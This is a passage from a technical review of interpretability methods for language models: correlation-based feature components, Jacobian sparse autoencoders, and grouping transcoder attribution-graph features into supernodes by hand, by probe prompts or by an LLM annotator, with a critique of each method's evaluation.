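Features that fire only once meet the 0.9 threshold if they fire on the same token. A feature for China, one for Asia and one for capitalised names would all join the same component if each fired only on the word "China" in this prompt and they sat in adjacent layers. By the standard that Balcells and colleagues suggest, a single shared firing is far too little evidence. The match between the China components from different prompts is also less surprising if a component mostly collects the rarer features that fire on the word "China", because another prompt containing that word should then give a similar collection.

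The last row of the table matters most for the division into concepts and relations. The prompt contains the country once but repeats "The capital city of" four times. A feature that fires once on the country can't link directly to one that fires equally in all four sentences, because their correlation is at most 0.47. The layout therefore pushes concepts and relations into separate components whether or not the model treats them separately. (A chain of links could still join them, because correlations above 0.9 don't carry over from one step to the next. After four links, the features at the two ends can have a correlation of zero.)

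The steering results partly address this objection. Deng and colleagues found the components using completed examples but tested them with direct questions, such as asking for China's capital in two words at most. These questions contain no examples and mention the country and the relation once each. If the components were only a by-product of repetition, steering them should not have changed the answers so precisely. The 90 per cent rate for changing the country and the relation together is especially hard to explain that way.

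The transfer is good evidence that the components have the roles Deng and colleagues give them, at least for countries. It is much weaker evidence about the boundaries between them, because Deng and colleagues did not extract new components from the direct questions. A prompt that states China's currency and language before asking for its capital would reverse the layout, so that the country repeats and each relation appears once. If the same components emerged, the division would look like a property of the model.

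Another check would not need prompts. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) links features in adjacent layers by multiplying the decoder weights of one layer by the encoder weights of the next, the same kind of fixed dot product that connects transcoder features. The check would test whether features inside a component have stronger links of this kind than other features that fire on the same token.

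### Selection, single features and side effects

Deng and colleagues extracted the components automatically but chose among them by hand, partly by their effects. For countries, they looked for components whose removal changed the answer in a way that made sense, such as replacing Beijing with another capital, so that change isn't independent evidence that the component represents China. For the other tasks, they also used effects to decide which unions to form. They believe a simple algorithm could make these choices by ranking components by effect and keeping what overlaps between prompts, but they have not tested one.

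They also chose the steering strength that gave the highest success rate on the same trials they reported, so the reported figures are somewhat optimistic. A user who had to set the strength in advance could do much worse. Success in changing the country was 96 per cent at a strength of 0.10, 84 per cent at 0.15 and 22 per cent at 0.25, and success in changing a translated word fell from 75 to 51 per cent between 0.05 and 0.10. Relations were less sensitive to strength, with success in changing the translation language staying above 90 per cent from 0.20 to 0.45.

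On the country task, Deng and colleagues found that steering with full components succeeded 96 per cent of the time for concepts, 93 per cent for relations and 90 per cent for both together. When they used only the feature in each component whose removal had the largest effect, the rates fell to 83, 83 and 75 per cent. They conclude that the model spreads each concept over a population of features. But if many of those features are near-copies in successive layers, the advantage may come from intervening on one concept at many depths. Steering with one feature per layer would help separate these explanations, as would steering with random groups of features that match the component in size and fire on the same token.

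They also tested for side effects by removing components and asking unrelated questions. Removing country components left accuracy at 100 per cent on verbs and on other country questions, and at 93 per cent on translation. Removing translation components lowered accuracy on other translations to 83 per cent and affected nothing else. Verb components were far less specific. Without them, accuracy fell to 73 per cent on countries, 64 per cent on translation and 63 per cent on other verb questions. All these interventions also replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which itself disturbs the model. Country components therefore do fairly well on the separation test described at the start, and verb components do badly, though with only three narrow tasks we can't tell what else the components do.

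Deng and colleagues also tried the method on transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, using the translation task, and could change the language only 27 per cent of the time. They had to lower the correlation threshold to 0.7, which gave large, overlapping components, and then had to keep only the features unique to each language. For some prompts, they could remove nearly all the most active features without changing the answer. They attributed this partly to information in the reconstruction error. It may also matter that a transcoder feature describes what one MLP block adds, while an SAE feature can describe something that earlier layers wrote and later layers pass along. If so, correlation between adjacent layers works best where features persist and is less useful for finding how one feature produces a different one.

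## Training dictionaries so that few features influence each other: Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Correlation can show that two features in adjacent layers fire on the same tokens, but it is a poor way to find out how an MLP block turns some features into others. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measure this directly. They train one SAE on the input of an MLP block and another on its output, then calculate how much each output feature would change if each input feature changed slightly. During training, they penalise these influences so that each output feature depends on only a few input features.

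Ordinary SAEs learn their dictionaries separately, and nothing in their training limits how many input features affect each output feature. An output feature may therefore depend a little on every feature active before the MLP. Farnik and colleagues compare this to a computer program, in which a function is readable with 5 arguments but not with 32,000.

### Two dictionaries and the map between them

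Both dictionaries are TopK SAEs. The encoder gives every feature a score, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero, so training needs no separate penalty to keep most features inactive. Call the MLP's input x and its output y. The map from input features to output features is

f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ d_x ∘ τ_k

which runs from right to left. The function τ_k keeps the k largest input features, the decoder d_x rebuilds x from them, f is the MLP itself, and the encoder e_y turns the result into output features. The Jacobian of this map is a table J, in which the entry Jᵢⱼ gives the change in output feature i per unit of change in input feature j. The loss is

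MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

The first two terms are the mean squared reconstruction errors of the two SAEs. The third is the average size of the influences between active features, multiplied by a coefficient λ. When λ is zero, minimizing the loss trains two ordinary SAEs.

Farnik and colleagues first trained the output SAE on the MLP's output for the reconstruction x̂. Training was unstable because every change in the input SAE also changed the output SAE's training data. They switched to running the MLP on the real x, which also keeps both SAEs closer to the model's actual activity.

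### From a trillion entries to about a thousand per token

With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full set of Jacobians would have about a trillion entries, nearly all of them zero. If output feature i isn't among the top k, a small change in the input leaves it at zero, so its row of the Jacobian is zero. On the input side, τ_k makes the derivative zero for every inactive feature, though it doesn't change the activations, since only k of them are nonzero to begin with. That leaves at most k × k nonzero entries per token, or 1,024 when k is 32.

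Farnik and colleagues derive those entries by hand for the kind of MLP that GPT-2 uses, which has a simple nonlinearity φ. The derivation is the chain rule applied in four steps:

1. Raising input feature j by a small amount moves the reconstruction along its decoder direction dⱼ.
2. Hidden neuron ℓ has input weights w_ℓ, so its input z_ℓ changes by w_ℓ · dⱼ per unit.
3. The neuron's output changes by that amount times φ′(z_ℓ), the slope of the nonlinearity at its current input.
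4. The neuron writes to y along a direction v_ℓ, and output feature i reads this through its encoder vector eᵢ, which contributes a factor eᵢ · v_ℓ.

Adding up the neurons gives

Jᵢⱼ = Σ_ℓ (eᵢ · v_ℓ) φ′(z_ℓ) (w_ℓ · dⱼ)

Computing this for all active pairs at once takes three matrix multiplications and a few fast elementwise operations, whereas automatic differentiation would need k backward passes through the network.

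An invented case with two neurons shows how an entry depends on the text. Suppose feature j drives the neurons by 0.5 and 1.0, and they push feature i by 0.4 and −0.5. On a token where the slopes are 1 and 0.1, the entry is 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 − 1.0 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15, so feature j promotes feature i. On another token, where both slopes are 1, the entry is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and feature j suppresses feature i. Between transcoder features, the dot product behind an attribution edge is the same on every token. A Jacobian SAE keeps the real MLP in the calculation, so it gives a different table of entries for every token.

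The Jacobian term adds only about 9 per cent to training time on the smallest model. Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes, while training two ordinary SAEs would take 66 minutes, at 33 minutes each.

### What the penalty changed in Pythia

Most of the main results come from layer 15 of the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models. Farnik and colleagues trained each pair of dictionaries on 300 million tokens with k = 32. The Jacobian entries between active features are almost never exactly zero, so the team counted how many exceeded small thresholds such as 0.01, and found far fewer with the penalty than without it.

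At a λ of about 0.5, the Jacobian was much sparser and the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions only slightly less well. For the 70-million-parameter model, the equivalent value was about 1, and quality fell at higher values. Nearly all the loss in quality was in the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues don't explain why. One possible cause is that training fixes the length of the decoder vectors but not the encoder vectors. The Jacobian contains the input SAE's decoder and the output SAE's encoder, so shrinking the output encoder lowers the penalty, but it also weakens the output features and makes the reconstruction worse.

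The same possibility casts doubt on the main result, because if all of a Jacobian's entries shrink, fewer will exceed any given threshold even though the Jacobian is no sparser. To check, Farnik and colleagues treated the Jacobian as one long list of numbers and computed several norms. Halving every entry would halve every norm, whereas removing only the small entries would lower the sum of absolute values but leave the maximum unchanged. They found mostly the second pattern, although the entries also shrank slightly overall.

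The features scored about as well as those of ordinary SAEs on an automated interpretability test, but the connections between them were harder to interpret. In one of the strongest pairs, both features fire just before the "'t" of words such as "didn't" and "couldn't". The Jacobian entry for this pair is about 0.39 and the input feature reaches about 20, so a linear estimate of its contribution is about 8, roughly the size of the output feature's activation. The two features seem to have nearly the same meaning on either side of the MLP. A graph with many such edges would give pairs of near-copies rather than larger modules, but there are too few published examples to show how common these edges are.

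In a sample of 10,000 tokens from the smallest model, the correlations among the two features' activations and the Jacobian entry were mostly around 0.1, although Farnik and colleagues had also expected influences to be larger when the two features fire more strongly. The sample is small, but it suggests that grouping features by correlated activity could give quite different results from grouping them by influence through an MLP.

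### Does a small derivative mean a small effect?

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, which may differ from the effect of removing a feature altogether by ablation. Farnik and colleagues therefore subtracted 1 from individual input features, whose median activation was 2.5, and measured the change in active output features. In 97.7 per cent of 10 million input-output feature pairs, the Jacobian entry nearly matched the size of the change.

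This is because most of the relations are linear. In a sample of 10,000 pairs from the smallest model, 88 per cent were linear over the normal range of activations. Another 10 per cent were flat up to some point, then jumped and became linear, and 2 per cent had some other shape.

The 97.7 per cent figure is only limited reassurance, because the penalty makes most entries close to zero, and a rule that always predicted no change would presumably be right for many pairs too. The failures include a distinct cluster, about 2 per cent of pairs, in which the entry is near zero but the actual change is large. Usually the input feature's value was just above a jump, and subtracting 1 switched the output feature off. These are the worst errors for finding modules, because the graph lacks an edge where there is a strong effect.

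Each input feature belongs to 32 active pairs, so if 2.3 per cent of pairs fail, changing one feature gives about 0.7 wrong predictions on average. The test leaves out inactive features that would switch on in response to the change.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026, a different Li from the one who reported the lobes) counts both the features that enter an SAE's selection and those that leave it. The experiments use ordinary TopK SAEs one layer apart, with attention as well as an MLP between them. Setting a single feature to zero changed which features the next SAE selected in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for most of the total change in activations. A Jacobian computed with the original selection misses all the features that enter.

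Li's correction adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including inactive ones, and then picks the top k again. On one pair of SAEs for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change scores 1. But when Li wrote the predicted features back into the model on a subject-verb agreement task, the correction increased the average error in predicting the effect on the output from 0.146 to 0.285, which is worse than the 0.237 from predicting no effect.

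Many of these switches therefore seem to come from the dictionary's cutoff and have little to do with the model. One feature drops out, another replaces it, and the reconstruction error absorbs most of the difference. This evidence comes from only one task and one pair of dictionaries, but it supports using the simpler Jacobian as a guide to the model's behaviour, even though that Jacobian predicts the features badly.

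### A control with random weights

A method for finding learned structure should find less of it in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on ordinary SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which shares three authors with the Jacobian SAE paper. They used Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version of the test, they replaced every weight with random noise matching the mean and variance of its original matrix. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token in the model, and randomised everything else.

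Heap and colleagues scored automatic descriptions of 100 features from each SAE by how well a model could use each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. Scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models. The test itself worked, since scores fell close to chance when each token was given a fresh random vector every time it appeared.

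Text is sparse before any network processes it, since a particular word appears in only a few places, and a random network seems to preserve some of that sparsity. An SAE trained on a random network can then learn a feature that responds to a single word, and such a feature is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differ in how many different tokens each feature responds to. In later layers, features from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those from random models still responded to only one or a few. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs learn something extra from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing extra.

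The same control would be useful for the lobes of Gemma 2 2B. Clustering the features of a randomised model would show how much of the division into lobes comes from the text alone.

Jacobian sparsity distinguishes trained models from re-initialised ones better. Farnik and colleagues found substantially fewer large Jacobian entries in trained models, with both ordinary and Jacobian SAEs. The penalty also increased sparsity by a larger relative amount in trained models. So the sparse connections come at least partly from training. However, the comparison counts entries above fixed thresholds, and random weights could change these counts by changing the overall scale of the Jacobian. The check on norms dealt with the effect of the penalty, so it doesn't rule this out.

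### Two tables with the same sparsity

A sparse table of influences can still have no modules. For example, 8 input features could each influence exactly two of 8 output features with equal strength. The table below shows two ways to arrange these 16 edges.

| Input feature | Outputs it influences: blocks | Outputs it influences: ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
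| 4 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 |
| 5 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 |
| 6 | 5, 6 | 6, 7 |
| 7 | 7, 8 | 7, 8 |
| 8 | 7, 8 | 8, 1 |

Both arrangements fill 16 of the 64 possible entries, or 25 per cent, and give every feature two edges. The Jacobian penalty is the same for both, so it does not favour either one during training. But the blocks form four separate modules, each with two inputs and two outputs, while the ring is a single closed chain with no best place to divide it.

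The modularity score Q does not separate the blocks from the ring very clearly. For the blocks, all the edge weight lies inside the four groups, and a quarter of it would be expected there by chance, so Q = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Cutting the ring into four arcs of four features leaves 12 of the 16 edges inside the arcs, so Q = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. Any graph with 8 inputs and 8 outputs in which every feature has two edges can be divided with a Q of at least 0.50, so no such graph has a lower best score than the ring. A Q of 0.50 would still pass for a respectable score in many studies.

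Two other checks distinguish the ring from the blocks. Shifting all four of the ring's cuts by one feature gives different groups with exactly the same Q, so repeated runs of a clustering algorithm would return different groups. The eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian also differ. The first four are 0 and the fifth is 1 for the blocks, which is a clear gap, while the fourth and fifth are both about 0.29 for the ring.

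An intervention would also distinguish the blocks from the ring. Suppose each output is the sum of its two inputs, and we ablate inputs 1 and 2. In the blocks, outputs 1 and 2 drop to zero and no other output changes. In the ring, output 2 drops to zero, and one of the two inputs is lost from both output 1 and output 3, which belongs to the neighbouring arc.

Farnik and colleagues measure the Jacobian's sparsity, but they don't cluster it or report any modules. A rise in Q as λ increases would not be enough to show that there are modules, because the maximum Q of a random graph also rises as the graph gets sparser.

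Combining the tables for separate tokens into a single graph also takes care. An entry can be nonzero only when both features are active, so adding up the tables over a large text would partly reproduce a co-activation graph. Averaging each entry over the tokens where both features fire avoids this, but leaves little data for most pairs. In 10,000 web documents, the median pair in the 410-million-parameter model had a nonzero entry on only 6 tokens. The sizes were fairly steady, with a median standard deviation of about 30 per cent of the median average size. Entries with opposite signs can also cancel, so averaging 0.15 and −0.3 would hide most of the influence.

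### Gated MLPs and longer stretches of the model

Many recent models use gated MLPs, in which each hidden neuron multiplies two signals computed from the input. The hand-derived formula doesn't cover these, though Farnik and colleagues expected the extension to be fairly easy. Shabalin and Piotrowski have since written out the Jacobian for Gemma's gated MLP as part of their study of transcoders:

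J(x) = W_down [diag(σ′(g) ⊙ u) W_g + diag(σ(g)) W_u], where g = W_g x and u = W_u x

Here σ is the nonlinearity applied to the gate g, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first term covers changes that act through the gate, and the second covers changes in the signal u that the gate scales. Multiplying by the active encoder vectors on the left and the active decoder directions on the right would again give a k × k table. Shabalin and Piotrowski use the formula to evaluate transcoders, not to train Jacobian SAEs.

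The Jacobian is harder to compute across longer stretches of a model. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) extended the formula to include the skip connection, which carries the activation vector around the MLP and adds it to the MLP's output. They had to replace layer normalisation, a rescaling step that makes every coordinate depend on all the others, with a function that treats each coordinate separately. They estimate that for one full-length text in GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian of layer normalisation alone would take 768 megabytes, and the Jacobian of self-attention, which also links different tokens, would take 2.25 terabytes.

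They also tested Jacobian SAEs on the MLPs of a four-layer toy model with 216,000 parameters. Their benchmark ranks the connections between two dictionaries by importance, removes the less important ones and measures how much the model's predictions change. Summed over the layers, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.54 per cent better than ordinary TopK SAEs, but they were better only in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last.

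The total is modest in large part because of poor reconstruction. Fillingham and colleagues also measured drift from the dictionaries' own output with all connections in place, which largely removes this effect. By this measure, with the best λ for each layer, the score improved by about 81 and 91 per cent in the middle layers. The penalty concentrates the computation in fewer connections there, but it also makes the dictionaries describe the model less accurately. In the last layer, no value of λ helped on either measure.

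Fillingham and colleagues propose Staircase SAEs for longer stretches of the model. Each layer's dictionary contains all the features of the earlier dictionaries plus some new ones, so a feature that persists across layers can keep the same entry instead of reappearing as several near-copies. Across whole transformer layers, Staircase SAEs scored 63 per cent better than TopK SAEs when the benchmark score was divided by the number of possible connections. Without that division they scored 29 per cent worse, because their larger dictionaries allow many more connections. The design may reduce duplicate features, but it doesn't clearly give a smaller graph to divide into modules.

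## Supernodes in transcoder attribution graphs: grouping by hand, by probe prompts and by language model

A Jacobian covers only one MLP block, but the fixed dot products between transcoder features make it practical to trace influence through a whole model. Tracing all the connections between active features on one prompt gives an attribution graph. Its nodes include the active features, and its edges are estimates of how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

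The attribution graph for an eight-word prompt can contain more than a thousand features, so researchers merge nodes that seem to play the same role into supernodes. They have done this by hand, with fixed rules, or with a language model. Neither automated method uses the graph's edges, so the resulting groups could be parts of the computation or just features with similar descriptions.

### What an edge measures

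The product that Dunefsky and colleagues introduced covers a single token. Following influence between tokens means going through attention. Suppose feature i fires on "Dallas" and feature j fires on a later "is". An attention head at "is" gives "Dallas" a weight α and transforms what it reads there with a fixed matrix M. The contribution along this path is

zᵢ × α × (M dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of i and eⱼ is the encoder vector of j. If zᵢ is 3, α is 0.5 and the dot product is 0.4, feature i adds 0.6 to what feature j receives.

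Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extend this to every route between two features that doesn't pass through a third:

edge from i to j = zᵢ × (J dᵢ · eⱼ)

J is the linear map from the place where i writes to the place where j reads. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so its edge is a sum of such terms. To make the map linear, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights and the divisors that normalise the model's activation vectors at their values on the prompt. The edges into a feature, plus a constant, then add up exactly to its input before the nonlinearity. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph can't explain why the head attends to "Dallas" with a weight of 0.5.

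Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the most likely output tokens, and for reconstruction errors.

### Pruning a graph and scoring what remains

Most active features have little effect on the output, and pruning removes them. For each node, the procedure converts the absolute values of the incoming edges into shares of their total. It then calculates each node's influence by multiplying the shares along each path from the node to the output and adding up the products. It keeps the most influential nodes that together account for a chosen fraction of the total influence, such as 80 per cent, and prunes the edges in a similar way. Because the procedure uses absolute values, a feature that suppresses the answer counts as much as one that promotes it.

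Two scores measure how well a graph explains the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence.

| Node | Share from features or tokens | Share from errors | Influence on the output |
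|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Austin" | 0.9, from "say Austin" | 0.1 | 1 |
| "say Austin" | 0.8, from "Texas" | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| "Texas" | 0.9, from the token "Dallas" | 0.1 | 0.72 |

The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65, because errors compound along a path. Completeness is about 0.87 because it gives partial credit at every step.

For a smaller diagram, the same scores count every omitted feature as an error. Leaving out "Texas" would reduce the replacement score to 0 and completeness to 0.47. But merging "Texas" and "say Austin" into one supernode would change neither score, because the scores measure which features were kept, not how they were grouped.

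### Dropping the prompt

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but a researcher looking for modules would rather cluster the whole dictionary once. Global weights seem to allow this, because removing the activation, attention and normalisation from an edge leaves only the fixed dot product dᵢ · eⱼ, summed over layers for a cross-layer transcoder.

Ameisen and colleagues found that interference clutters these weights. Two features can have a large dot product even if they never fire together, in which case the model never uses the connection. A rough calculation shows how common this could be. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 1/√2,304, or 0.02. A public cross-layer transcoder for this model has about 2.5 million features over 26 layers, or about 96,000 per layer. If their decoder directions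 were random, about 260 features in a single earlier layer would have a dot product with feature j of more than three times the typical size. A few dozen genuine inputs could easily be hard to distinguish from these.

Considering only the features active on a prompt removes most of this clutter. If 50 of the 96,000 features fire on a token, only 0.14 of them on average would exceed that size by chance.

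To clean up the global weights, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each one by a statistic of how the two features fire together. One version uses the average activation of the source, weighted by the activation of the target. This removes links between features that never fire together, but it also brings co-activation back into the measure. If source feature i is always active at 5 when target feature j fires, a weight of 0.06 that arose by chance becomes 0.3. A genuine link of 0.3 whose source is active at 5 in only a tenth of j's firings becomes 0.15. Clustering the adjusted weights would therefore give groups that partly reflect shared topics, as happens when adding Jacobians over a large text.

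### Dallas, Texas and Austin by hand

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one prompt, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and they wanted to know whether it first worked out that the state was Texas.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" merged features by hand into groups called "Dallas", "capital", "state", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". It grouped them by the text on which each feature fires most strongly, the output tokens the feature promotes and its position in the graph. The "say" features promote a word, while the "Texas" features represent the state itself. Some features also fire on unrelated things and were grouped only by the meaning that matters in the prompt being studied. So a hand-made supernode is a module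 for one prompt, and the same feature could belong to a different group in another.

The merged graph has two branches leading to "say Austin", one from "Dallas" through "Texas" and the other from "capital" through "say a capital". It also has a direct link from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association between the two cities.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the branches by suppressing one group at a time and measuring the effect on the others. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but largely spared "Texas". They also replaced the "Texas" features with features from other prompts. The California features made the model answer "Sacramento", the Georgia features "Atlanta",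 and the China features "Beijing", although some replacements needed stronger steering than others.

This is good evidence that the branches are distinct, since an intervention that merely damaged the model would have weakened both. The replacement test is also demanding, because the features for California don't specify Sacramento and the model still has to produce the capital.

The tests are less informative about individual features within a group. Suppressing the whole "Texas" group would give the same result if only one of its features produced the group's entire effect. Moving features between groups and repeating the interventions would test the group boundaries, but would lengthen a process that already takes one to two hours per graph.

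### Probe prompts and rules

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) replace the reading with measurements and fixed rules. They use Gemma 2 2B and the public cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features.

Where a feature fires on the original prompt can be misleading about its role. One layer-20 feature fires on the final "is" of the Dallas prompt. It could detect the word "is", respond to questions about places, or promote a particular answer. To distinguish these cases, a language model lists the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five short probes with similar grammar, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas".

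On the probes, the feature fires on "is", "as" and "the", most strongly on "the" right before "capital". Birardi and Paulo label it "Say (capital)". Even this label is somewhat uncertain, because the feature also fires on "is" before "Austin". It could promote the word "capital", the names of capitals, or both.

For each feature, the method records the peak in each probe (the token where the feature fires most strongly) and how concentrated the feature's activity is. It separates content words from a list of 87 function words such as "is", "the" and "of". It then assigns each feature the first role in the table whose conditions the feature meets.

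| Role | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Semantic, one word | One peak token, which accounts for at least 80% of the probes |
| Say X | Nearly always peaks on function words, fires much more strongly there than on content words, and is in layer 7 or later |
| Relationship | Fires diffusely, with a median of (peak − mean) / peak below 0.45 |
| Semantic, several words | Is in layer 3 or earlier, or doesn't clearly favour function words |

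The first version of the method, from November 2025, had three categories, only one of them for semantic features. In both versions, features with the same role and name form a supernode. A semantic feature is named after the content word where it fires most strongly. A Say X feature is named after a content word near its peak, within a seven-token window in the current version.

This makes every decision traceable, but a feature can only get a name that occurs in the probes. A feature that fires on every southern state would be named "Texas" if Texas were the only southern state in the probes. Birardi and Paulo chose the thresholds by reading a few pilot graphs, and did not measure how much the groups change when the thresholds are adjusted. The rules also depend on English grammar, and the first version failed on a French prompt until Birardi added French probes and function words.

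### High scores for any grouping

The first version reported scores for five prompts, covering two cities and their state capitals, the sport Michael Jordan plays, an antonym and a question about the diaphragm. The supernodes averaged 0.83 for completeness and 0.54 for replacement, compared with 0.90 and 0.70 for the graphs they came from.

These scores show that the method kept most of the influential features, but they can't show whether it grouped them well, for the reason given in the invented example. Birardi found the same limitation when comparing the method with two geometric clusterings of the Michael Jordan graph. All three kept the same 172 features and had nearly the same completeness and replacement scores.

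Birardi compared the groupings themselves using other measures. One baseline clustered features with similar activations across the prompt's tokens, and the other clustered features with similar layers and influence.

| Measure | Probe prompting | Similar activations | Similar layer and influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the peak token | 0.425 | 0.183 | 0.301 |
| Similarity of activation within groups | 0.762 | 0.130 | 0.415 |
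| Silhouette score | 0.124 | −0.386 | 0.707 |

The silhouette score is high when units are close to their own group and far from the others. Probe prompting scores best on the first two measures, but it has an obvious advantage there because it forms its groups partly by peak token. The clustering by layer and influence has a similar advantage on the silhouette score. The clustering by activations had a silhouette score below zero even though Birardi had tuned it for this score, which suggests that it was a weak baseline.

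The comparison also covered only one graph, and neither baseline used the edges. Louvain or spectral clustering on the edge weights would be the obvious baseline for any method that groups the nodes of an attribution graph.

### Swapping one state for another

The November version had no interventions. The 2026 version reports 44,596 of them, or 45,596 according to the abstract of the workshop version, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. Each intervention is meant to change the model's answer to a prompt about one entity into the answer for another. For example, Birardi and Paulo suppress the features for Indiana and amplify those for Minnesota to make the model say "Saint Paul" instead of "Indianapolis".

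For each pair, they considered every combination of three fields, such as the city, the state and the capital. If the default strength failed, they searched for a better one. They counted a success if the first token of the intended answer appeared in the model's continuation. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random features from outside the relevant supernodes, using the same number of features in each layer.

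| Domain | Pairs | Supernodes | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Another control used the most influential features in each graph, adding them until their total influence matched that of the supernodes. It succeeded for 4.2 per cent of the state pairs and 4.4 per cent of the book pairs. So the supernodes contain features specific to an entity, and choosing features by influence alone doesn't find them.

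In three of the four domains, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the supernodes did, but they did not redirect the model to the new one. This supports the warning that zeroing almost any active features will change something. A test that measured only the drop in the original answer would have favoured the random groups.

The swaps are weaker evidence about the boundaries between supernodes. When all three fields change together at the same strength, it makes no difference whether a feature is in the "Texas" group or the "Austin" group. Steering a subset of the fields does depend on the grouping, and subsets often worked better, as the full combination was the best choice for only 15 per cent of the state pairs. But a subset can include the capital, and amplifying features that make the model say "Austin" should produce "Austin" whether or not the model has a separate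 step for Texas. The success rate for steering the state alone would be the fairest comparison with the hand-made "Texas" group.

Birardi and Paulo compare their Dallas supernodes with a human grouping from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features and attribution graphs. Someone there had sorted 21 features of Gemma's Dallas graph into five supernodes, with a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The automatic method started from 1,182 features and sorted 458 of them into eight supernodes. Its scores were higher, at 0.83 and 0.53, as expected with about 22 times as many features.

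Birardi and Paulo then tried to steer the model to Austin from prompts about the other 49 states. Steering succeeded for 40 states with the automatic Texas groups and for 38 with the human ones. Both conditions used automatic groups for the suppressed state, so only the Texas groups differed. The similar results suggest that 21 well-chosen features are about as useful for steering as the much larger automatic set.

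### A language model as annotator

An even simpler approach is to describe every feature in words and ask a language model to group the descriptions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) does this for Gemma 2 2B with single-layer transcoders, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for both steps.

GPT-5 mini first writes a short description of each feature from five texts on which it fires and from the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. The sorting then has three phases:

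1. GPT-5 mini reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups.
2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, mostly to existing groups, and leaves irrelevant ones out.
3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

In all three phases, the language model that groups the features also receives the original prompt and the three most likely next tokens from the model being studied. Detailed instructions tell it to keep features for a concept separate from features that promote the corresponding word, and to leave out grammatical patterns. Grouping a graph of 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and grouping one of 585 features costs about 60 cents.

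Patel and colleagues compared the result with human groupings of 15 graphs. They had a language model describe each group from the descriptions of its members, then used two tests. In feature detection, a judge has to pick the one feature description out of ten that belongs to a member of the group. In text detection, it has to pick the five texts out of ten that activate members of the group.

| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
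|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Language model, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Language model, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| Language model, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | not reported |

The large gap in feature detection is probably weak evidence about the quality of the groups, because the annotator forms its groups from feature descriptions and the test measures whether feature descriptions fit the group. A person who grouped two features because of their place in the graph would score lower for doing so.

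The wrong options also cause a problem because they come from features that the grouping left out. People grouped an average of 34 features per graph, so they probably left out many that would have fitted. If 5 per cent of the leftover features fit a given group, 37 per cent of questions with nine wrong options would contain at least one that also fits. When the language model sorts every feature, few such leftovers remain, which could explain the jump to 93.4 per cent.

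Text detection is closer to what the features do, and the human and automatic groups are about equal on it. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups scored 72.0 per cent and the automatic groups 70.9.

### Finding Texas in 97 graphs out of 100

Patel and colleagues also tried 100 prompts like the Dallas one, 50 about US states and 50 about countries. They counted a success if the pipeline produced a supernode for the state or country that links the city to the capital, which it did for 97 prompts. In two of the three failures, the pipeline missed features for the state or country that were in the graph. In the third, the pruned graph had no such features.

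A language model can supply the fact that Dallas is in Texas, and the instructions tell it to keep groups for intermediate steps of reasoning, so it can guess which groups to look for before it reads any descriptions. This doesn't make the 97 groups spurious, since each needs at least one feature whose description fits. The result shows that the graphs contain such features and that GPT-5 mini can pick them out when given the question. A harder test would hide the prompt and the predicted answer.

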